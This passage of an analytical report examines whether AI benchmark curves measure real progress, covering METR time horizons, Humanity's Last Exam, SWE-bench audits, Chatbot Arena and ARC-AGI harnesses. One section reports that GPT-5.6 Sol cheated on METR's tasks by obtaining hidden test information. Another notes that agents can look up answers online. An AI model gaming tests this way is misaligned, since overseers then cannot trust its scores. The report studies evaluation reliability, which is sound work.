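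It can't be the whole explanation, because growth remained fast afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every four months, or slightly faster, in a range where Fithian found doublings to be roughly equal in difficulty. Comparing pairs of models is crude because the confidence intervals are wide, but the figures suggest that the speed-up was real and that the 89-day estimate for models since 2024 overstates it.

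### From doubling time to date

The appeal of the trend is that anyone can extend it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organization 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2026 that the most capable available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He inferred this from Anthropic's internal capability index, so it is already an extrapolation and not a METR measurement. Suppose that 40 hours is right, and that the milestone is a task that takes a person a full work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to grow by a factor of 50. Since log₂ 50 is 5.6, that takes 5.6 doublings:

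- at 3.6 months per doubling, about 20 months, or July 2028 if the count starts in November 2026;
- at seven months per doubling, about 40 months, or March 2030.

Both doubling times come from METR's data, one from recent models and the other from the whole period since 2019. Using the longer one doubles the projected wait. Errors in the starting point affect it less, as a few variations show.

| Starting point | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
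|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 20 | 40 |
| 92 hours (true horizon 2.3 times longer) | 16 | 31 |
| 17 hours (true horizon 2.3 times shorter) | 25 | 48 |
| 8 hours (80% success instead of 50%) | 29 | 56 |

The last row assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Requiring 80% reliability adds 8 to 16 months, more than a 2.3-fold error in the horizon does.

Reasonable people disagree about which growth rate to use. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed to a rapid increase in the computing power used for reinforcement learning, which cannot continue at the same rate once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of the total. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet, but a fit to several years of models would be slow to reveal one.

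The trend might also not be exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another LessWrong post, fitted four growth models to the data from Time Horizon 1.1. All four fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve in March 2025, and because METR has seen no slowdown that would justify the S-shaped curve favored by the analysis mentioned earlier. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so a good exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling above the current horizon.

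Checking the forecast directly will be difficult even if the trend continues. Timing one person on a 2,000-hour task would take a year, and the time horizon of frontier models would grow tenfold in that year if it doubled every 3.6 months. METR would have to rely almost entirely on estimated lengths for such tasks, as it already does for most tasks above eight hours.

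## How the choice of benchmarks and results biases the curve

Accurate scores can still produce a misleading curve if people choose tasks or results that make the rise look steeper. The argument's second premise assumes they don't. Four such choices matter most.

| Choice | What people tend to do | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to build | Prefer self-contained tasks that are cheap to score | Higher, and probably steeper, than for work in general |
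| Which questions to keep | Drop questions that current models can answer | Starts near zero and has more room to rise |
| Which benchmarks to follow | Lose interest in tests where scores don't move | Steeper on average, because flat curves drop out of sight |
| Which results to publish | Report the best model, the best run and the favorable tests | Higher, but steeper only if the selection grows stronger over time |

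### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organized it because the best models were scoring above 90% on older exams such as MMLU. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, with a prize pool of $500,000. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they accepted only questions with a definite answer that could be graded automatically. The exam therefore contains no essays, designs or experiments.

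Contributors first had to test their questions on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more models for questions without images. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Human reviewers then cut these to the 3,000 in the first public release, according to Scale AI, and later checks brought the exam to its present size.

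The screening rejected the question in roughly four out of five attempts. Some attempts were probably reworded versions of the same question, but the models would almost certainly have scored much higher on the unscreened questions than on the exam. When the exam launched in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%.

Scores have since risen a long way. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives a best score of 48.4% as of February 12, 2026, compared with about 90% for human experts in their own fields. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* now ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 61.4%.

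### How filtering creates a rise

Filtering alone can produce a rise in scores. In a simplified example, designers write 500 hard questions and 500 easier ones. A model has a 10% chance of solving each hard question and a 50% chance of solving each easier one, so it would score about 30% on the full set. The designers run the model once and keep only the questions it fails, which leaves an average of 450 hard questions and 250 easier ones.

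The model's score on these 700 questions is zero by construction. If the designers run the same model again, it should solve 45 of the hard questions and 125 of the easier ones, which would raise its score to 170 out of 700, or about 24%.

The rebound is smaller if a question has to defeat the model several times.

| Failures required | Questions kept | Score on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 24% |
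| 2 | 530 | 19% |
| 5 | 311 | 12% |

The launch scores on Humanity's Last Exam came from new runs after the screening, so the screening models' low scores already include the rebound, and the published curve starts after it. Phan and colleagues attribute these low scores partly to the design of the exam and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. But random variation between runs cannot explain a rise from 8% to 61%.

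The questions were also hard for Grok 2, which wasn't used in the screening. It scored 3.0%, close to GPT-4o. The filter selected questions that were difficult for that whole generation of models. Later models had to improve to answer them, but the curve started near zero because of how the designers chose the questions. If they had added a few thousand easier ones, the same models would have produced a higher and flatter curve.

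### Wrong answers also pass the filter

Screening questions against models tends to let through those with wrong answer keys, because they look too hard for AI. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts involved a wrong key, nearly all of those 2,100 questions would pass the screening, and they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 that went to human review. Reviewers could catch some of these errors, but the organizers did not expect them to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes.

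Researchers dispute how many errors remain. After two rounds of audits and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. In biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one reviewer's dissent counted as disagreement. They argue that an outside audit used something close to this one-reviewer rule, and that some correct answers depend on an obscure paper or on a contributor's own experiments.

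*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) checked the whole exam, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. These counts overstate the exam's flaws because some revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. Where revisions changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Its score on all the text-only questions rose from 33% to 43%. If its scores on the other questions stayed the same, those changes affected about a quarter of the text-only questions.

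Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops some of the models they tested. They also used AI models' answers as evidence when looking for errors, although human experts made the final decisions. If the experts sometimes deferred to a wrong answer that several models gave, the corrected scores are too high.

The seven models with detailed results gained 8 to 12 points, with no sign that the strongest gained most. For scores between 20% and 40%, the errors therefore seem to have lowered the curve without changing its slope much. They will matter more as scores approach the ceiling.

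### The benchmark lottery

Which method or model looks best can depend on the tests that researchers happen to use. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that choosing different tasks from common benchmark collections could substantially change how machine-learning methods compared. A method that wins because the popular tests suit it may attract more work and then improve further. The paper warns that the choice of benchmarks can bias the direction of the whole field in this way.

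Their results are about comparisons between methods, but the argument also applies to rates of progress. Suppose scores rise by 40 points a year on programming tests and by 10 points on tests of other skills. For the same models, an average of three programming tests and one other test would rise by 32.5 points a year, while an average of one programming test and three others would rise by 17.5.

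People tend to follow benchmarks that still separate the leading models, which tends to make progress look faster. A random choice of benchmarks could make it look either faster or slower. Suppose that out of ten benchmarks, three are stuck near 0%, three have reached the ceiling and four are rising by 30 points a year. The average annual rise is 12 points across all ten, but 30 points across the four that people still discuss.

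Leaving out the saturated tests is reasonable, but omitting the ones where AI scores near zero is more serious, because they are evidence of what AI still cannot do.

This selection can also affect research on benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) searched for errors in influential benchmarks. Part of its sample consisted of benchmarks cited in at least two of the release reports for five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. This is a sensible way to find the tests that developers rely on, but those tests aren't necessarily representative, because every developer has a reason to prefer tests that show improvement.

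### Plotting the best result

A score curve follows the best result so far, so luck tends to push it up. Suppose ten models have the same ability, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The average score will be about right, but the best score will be about 3 points too high on average, because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean.

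| Equal models tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

If companies released these 50 models one after another, the record would rise by 4.5 points on average with no progress. That rise is small compared with a climb of 50 points, but it can change which company holds the record or make a plateau look like slow improvement.

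The same bias can be large for time horizons, where errors are multiplicative. If ten equally capable models had independent errors, typically of about one doubling, the longest estimated horizon would on average be about 1.5 doublings too long, or nearly three times the true value. The real bias is probably smaller because METR gives the models the same tasks, and an error that affects every model equally doesn't change which one looks best.

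### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard of AI models. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had 10 private versions in the first three months of 2025, while the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

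The researchers then tried the practice themselves. Two identical copies of a small model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, answered that any developer may test several versions and that the ratings of the two identical copies were within the expected error. It also rejected Singh and colleagues' estimate of the advantage. Arena put the bias at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's expected win rate from 50% to less than 52%, and said the bias fades as new users vote. Singh and colleagues' estimates are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions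 in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

The best version can score higher through luck in the votes or because users really prefer it, and much of the disagreement comes from the difference between these two reasons. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanies Arena's position, separates them, while Singh and colleagues' simulation combined them. Luck produces a false gain, but according to the note, helping a developer find a version that users really prefer is part of a benchmark's job.

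Arena's estimate for luck is plausible. By the rule in the table above, a bias of 11 points from 50 versions implies an error of about 5 points in each rating. The identical copies had larger errors, about 11 points each if the published ranges are 95% intervals. With errors that large, the best of 50 equal versions would be rated about 25 points too high. The bias therefore depends on how many votes each version has when the developer chooses one, and later votes should correct it.

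But new votes can't correct for the versions that a company never publishes. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first reply had skipped this point. If a company publishes one good version and hides dozens of worse ones, outsiders can't tell how reliably it builds good models. A version can also win votes because it suits Arena's users, without being better at other work. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

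### Which results developers report

Developers also choose which test results to include when they announce a model, and *GardenBench* (2026) points out that they can leave out the weaker ones. Outsiders struggle to measure how often this happens. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) catalogs the benchmarks that 35 developers report, but it can't include tests that a developer ran and didn't publish.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model had the combination of abilities that Llama 4's best scores suggest.

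*The Benchmark Trap* also reports that OpenAI paid to create FrontierMath and kept this secret until it announced the o3 model, which it promoted partly with a FrontierMath score. A company that funds a test and then decides whether to advertise the result can influence both which benchmarks exist and which results the public sees.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared nine benchmarks on which a leading developer had published at least one score with ten that had no such scores. If developers trained for the tests they report, or hid their bad results, models should appear more capable on the nine. The paper found no statistically significant difference. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect, and a single published score was enough to put a benchmark among the nine. Still, the result makes it less likely that selective reporting accounts for most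 of the measured progress.

### Why public curves can also be too low

Other choices make AI look less capable than it is. A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting its best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, and attempts are independent. A tester whose budget allows only one attempt per problem would report a score of 30%. If the model can try five times and a program picks out a correct solution, its score rises to 83%.

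*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined how developers report tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Many reports gave basic information about elicitation, but often not enough for readers to judge whether the results were close to the model's true capability. Developers may also have less reason to seek a high score on these tests than on mathematics tests, because evidence of a dangerous ability can oblige them to add costly safeguards.

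Companies also have models that the public hasn't seen. The private versions on Chatbot Arena are a mild example, since most of them probably differed little from the released models. The gap between private and public models is larger when a company uses a much better model internally for months before publishing its scores.

A constant delay between building a model and publishing its scores moves the public curve to a later date without changing its slope, but a growing delay makes progress look slower. If the delay grew from three to nine months over two years, the public would see 18 months of progress in 24 months, so the curve would rise at three-quarters of the true rate.

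Selection therefore doesn't always exaggerate progress. Even if the choice of benchmarks makes public curves too steep, the gap between public scores and what the best models can do could be growing.

### What a random sample would show

Researchers could measure part of the selection bias by making their choices before they see any results. They might list every benchmark published in 2024, draw 30 at random, commit to testing particular models with a fixed harness and budget, and publish every score, including those near zero. If scores on these 30 rose half as fast as scores on the benchmarks in developers' announcements, the announcements would be a poor guide to progress on benchmarks in general. Similar rates would mean that developers' selection of what to announce matters little.

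This design would leave some biases in place. Most tasks on the list would still be ones that are easy to score, and some designers would already have removed the questions that models could answer. Researchers could correct for this filtering if designers also released a random sample of the questions they rejected. To avoid favoring tasks that are easy to score, researchers would have to draw tasks from a list of the work people do.

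No published trend appears to rest on a sample of this kind, though several studies have used parts of the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used random subsets, but drew them all from a collection that was already selected. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* took the other part of its sample from recent papers in the benchmark track of NeurIPS, a major AI conference. That comes closer to a list that model developers did not choose, but the study looked for faulty questions and did not measure progress over time. Zhu's study of common factors fixed its hypotheses in advance but did not choose its benchmarks at random.

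## Leaked answers, targeted training, cheating and test set-up

The argument's third premise is that score gains do not come from leaked answers, targeted training, cheating or changes in the test set-up, such as a new harness or a bigger budget. If that premise were false, even a randomly chosen benchmark would mislead forecasters. When test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination.

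### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It writes a change to the code, and a program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the fix works. The other checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

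The issues and the human programmers' fixes are public, and AI developers use the same kind of code for training.

The original SWE-bench also had many unfair tests and vague problem descriptions. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely reported scores on this set when they announced models. The best model's 2% score in 2023 was on the original set, so a curve that joins it to later Verified scores partly reflects the cleaner test as well as better models.

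### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on the test had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the slowdown came from the models or the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

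They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task didn't specify, such as a function name that wasn't in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

These 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed only about 30 of the 500 problems and must have passed at least 50 of the 82. Some of the flawed problems are extremely hard rather than impossible. A good programmer might guess a function name from a project's conventions, though remembering the name is easier. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly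 ask for, and the model's written reasoning named the later version of the software that had introduced it.

OpenAI then probed three models for memorized material. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the model being tested to reproduce what it had memorized. A judge model graded the replies, and a second check made sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a fragment of one description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix.

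All three had therefore seen at least some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it didn't publish an estimate of how many points this added to any model's score. It stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of which are public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

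An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision confirmed that 200 of them were broken, while a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. Many had the same overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions as before. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, but a score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so the best model passed at least 105 tasks they considered broken. Thin tests can explain up to about 69 of those. In the other 36 or more, either the model met requirements that the engineers thought nobody could reasonably infer, or the engineers were too severe. Memorization is a weaker explanation here than on the Verified set, because OpenAI's probes had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but much less often, and no model could reproduce a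 complete fix.

Like the errors in FrontierMath, these flaws make a score near the top hard to interpret. But they can't by themselves explain a climb of 57 points in eight months, because the tasks had the same flaws at the start as at the end. The models or their harnesses must have changed.

### Measuring contamination with a parallel test

A memorization probe can show that a model has seen a question, but not how much that raised its score. Measuring the effect requires a parallel test, in which researchers write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare the model's scores on the original and new sets.

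In an invented example, a 2023 model scores 40% on both the old test and the new one, while a 2026 model scores 80% on the old test and 72% on the new. The gain is 40 points on the old test but 32 on the new one, so a fifth of the apparent progress was specific to the old questions. Without the 2023 model's equal scores, the 2026 model's eight-point drop could simply mean that the new questions were harder. With 500 questions in each test, the drop has a standard error of 2.7 points, so this method could easily miss a leak that raised scores by two or three points.

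In the classic study of this kind, from 2024, researchers re-created a popular set of school maths problems under the name GSM1k. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). That figure is the largest drop, and the models tested were much weaker than today's, so it is a poor guide to how much contamination inflates scores in 2026.

The survey also describes a newer problem, in which AI agents with web access can find a test's answers online while taking it. This inflates their scores even if the answers weren't in the training data. Testers can check for this by reading the agents' search records, or prevent it by cutting off web access.

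### Practicing for the test

Developers can raise a score without leaked answers by training on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post about METR's original task suite, points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could buy or generate similar tasks to train on, and solving one or two more of METR's tasks would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon.

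The post's author expects the trend to generalize poorly to other work because developers have commercial reasons to improve these skills in particular. The post doesn't accuse them of training for METR's chart. A METR researcher replied that he considers the small number and narrow range of tasks among the main reasons people overrate the measure.

A model trained for specific tasks really can do them, but its score on them doesn't show a broader ability. Researchers can check for broader ability by comparing progress on the targeted tasks with progress on related tasks that developers had no reason to train for.

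### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen, so that memorizing answers would be useless. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, keeps the puzzles it uses for official scoring private.

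Scores on the first version of ARC stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The second version requires solvers to combine several rules, and the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.03% under strict limits on computing power. A year later, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported a winning score of 91.25%. Commercial models, without those limits, had already reached about 85% by February 2026.

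Keeping the test puzzles private protected the answers, but models could still learn the puzzle format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes a model that received grids of numbers and correctly called 3 "green", following ARC's usual color code, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. The foundation concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data, but it couldn't tell whether the developer had included them deliberately.

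ARC Prize responded in March 2026 with a third version, a set of small interactive games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, described them as the only unsaturated general test of agentic intelligence.

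They lasted about six months. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with a second harness. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher figure and said the model "saturates" the benchmark.

### One model, two scores

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests. When a conversation gets too long, the adapter condenses the earlier parts so the model can keep using them, a method called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort.

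| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. It was also cheaper to run with the adapter at every effort setting. Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the standard harness keeps.

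OpenAI had argued in July that the harness is part of the system. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them in products that retain it. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Neither setting gave the model any information about the games, and the people who set the human baseline could also remember their earlier reasoning.

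ARC Prize accepts that this is a legitimate question to test but still reports the standard score. Its harness supplies all the information a player needs, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. A common interface also lets people compare models from different companies. Without one, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the engineering around it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. In another set-up, Astra could run its own code and wrote maze solvers and other tools for individual games, help that human testers did not have.

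A forecast of what companies can do with AI should include gains from the harness, because companies will use the best one they can get, but measuring how much the models themselves improved requires scores from a single harness. Many reports, including TNW's, mixed harnesses by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. On the standard harness, the gain was 55 points. With reasoning retained for both models, it was roughly 60, though Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Astra's score from unpublished ones. The gain was very large by either method, but mixing harnesses exaggerated it by more than half.

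Scores also depend on how much is spent on each task. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 at its highest effort setting. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, puts its lowest setting 23 points lower, which would place it just below the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The cost per task rises from $0.98 at the lowest setting to $10.04 at the highest. A curve of the best scores at any price therefore reflects both better models and bigger budgets, and a curve at a fixed cost per task could have a different slope.

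Even a published comparison between two current models may not score both under the same conditions. When OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The leaderboard had excluded from Fable's score nine tasks, 7% of the test, on which a fallback model had replaced Fable.

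### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating runs.

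| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

For the same model on the same tasks, the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that equals more than 16 months of progress.

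Counting cheating as failure makes the horizon too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success assumes that the model could have solved all of them. Leaving the runs out can also bias the estimate, because models probably cheat most on tasks they find hard, so many of the excluded runs would likely have been failures. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. If reviewers missed some cheating, even 11.3 hours could be too high.

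METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to interpret a bad measurement, but forecasters can't then use Sol as new evidence for the trend.

Testers catch this kind of cheating by reading transcripts and checking how a model got its result. They can then fix the flaw and rerun the task to see whether the model can do it without cheating. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate, like a score, is specific to the set-up tested.

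### How much of the rise is real?

The documented effects of contamination are small compared with the fastest rises in benchmark scores. Even if a model that scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified had passed all 82 flawed problems from memory, it would still score about 77% with those counted as failures. This calculation doesn't limit how much memory could have helped on the sound problems, which would take a parallel test to measure.

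The ARC-AGI-3 games allow a rough comparison of that kind. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones. Sol came out after the public games, so it may have been trained on them, or they may be easier. The same uncertainty applies to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), whose coding agents came close to the maximum score on the 25 public games. The paper warns that a model could still recognize a game from its appearance, even with the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers hidden, and it claims saturation only for the public set.

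Defenders of the curves reply that scores also rise on tests that models can't have seen. Their best example is the ARC-AGI-2 contest, where the score rose from 24% to 91% in a year. The puzzles are private and the winning systems can run offline, so leaked answers are very unlikely to explain the rise. However, contestants did build their systems for that one type of puzzle. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which later won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, attributed its gains in that contest to better base models and the ability to process images, and found that hand-crafted tools made its system worse. This suggests that general improvements in AI contributed to the rise, though it is one team's account of its own work.

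Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 to give private questions or hidden answers 60% of the weight, their first majority. Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer publishes) grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 took this as a sign that open models' scores had relied on practice with public questions. But the new index also gives much more weight to agentic work, and open models may be worse at that. The leaders' scores kept rising after the change, with Claude Fable 5.2 reaching 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Old leaks are unlikely to explain that gain, but targeted training and larger budgets could.

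The evidence makes it implausible that leaked answers produced most of the rise in scores since 2023. It gives much weaker grounds for trusting apparent changes in the speed of progress. A test's questions spread further online each year, and developers keep learning how to train for it and build better harnesses. If true ability on a test rises by 15 points in each of two years, and these effects add nothing in the first year but 6 points in the second, scores will rise by 15 points and then 21, so steady progress will look like a 40% speed-up.

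## Whether test performance carries over to real work

Even without leaked answers or cheating, a model's score only describes its performance on a test. The argument's fourth premise is that the ability behind the score carries over to real work. Whether it does depends on two properties of the test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test.

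A test can have construct validity without external validity, or the reverse. If models can pass a "reasoning" test by learning its format, the test lacks construct validity. A programming test might measure bug-fixing accurately but lack external validity because it poorly predicts how a model would do at a company where nobody writes clear bug reports.

### Construct validity in published benchmarks

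*Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of the papers behind 445 language-model benchmarks, all from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. The review examined construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. About a fifth of the papers never defined that ability, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested. About 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on tasks chosen because they were easy to obtain. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

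One mathematics benchmark reuses questions from an exam for students without calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model may score well even if it has trouble with larger numbers.

The review weights obscure and famous benchmarks equally, and a paper that lacks a definition may still describe a useful test. For example, SWE-bench takes its tasks from real projects, though it doesn't rest on any theory of programming ability. Evidence that compares test results with results at work is more useful to forecasters.

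METR had reason to expect a gap between test performance and real work when it introduced the time horizon in March 2025. It wrote then that AI agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. It also listed ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, most of which Witkin quotes in Transformer. Programs score the tasks, and the agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalize a single mistake. These differences probably all make the tests easier than real work.

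### Code that passes tests but fails review

A patch succeeds on SWE-bench Verified if it passes the hidden tests. The people who maintain a project also want code that they can read, that fits the rest of the project and that won't cause trouble later. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a study of this difference, which METR published in March 2026 as *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

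Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score.

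Models from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote the patches. Human contributors can normally respond to criticism, but these agents could not, and some rejected patches might have needed only one round of comments to become acceptable. The study therefore measures how much the automated score overstates finished work, not the most the models could do.

METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. This would mean the gap is growing, but METR considered the result only suggestive.

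### Do AI tools save programmers time?

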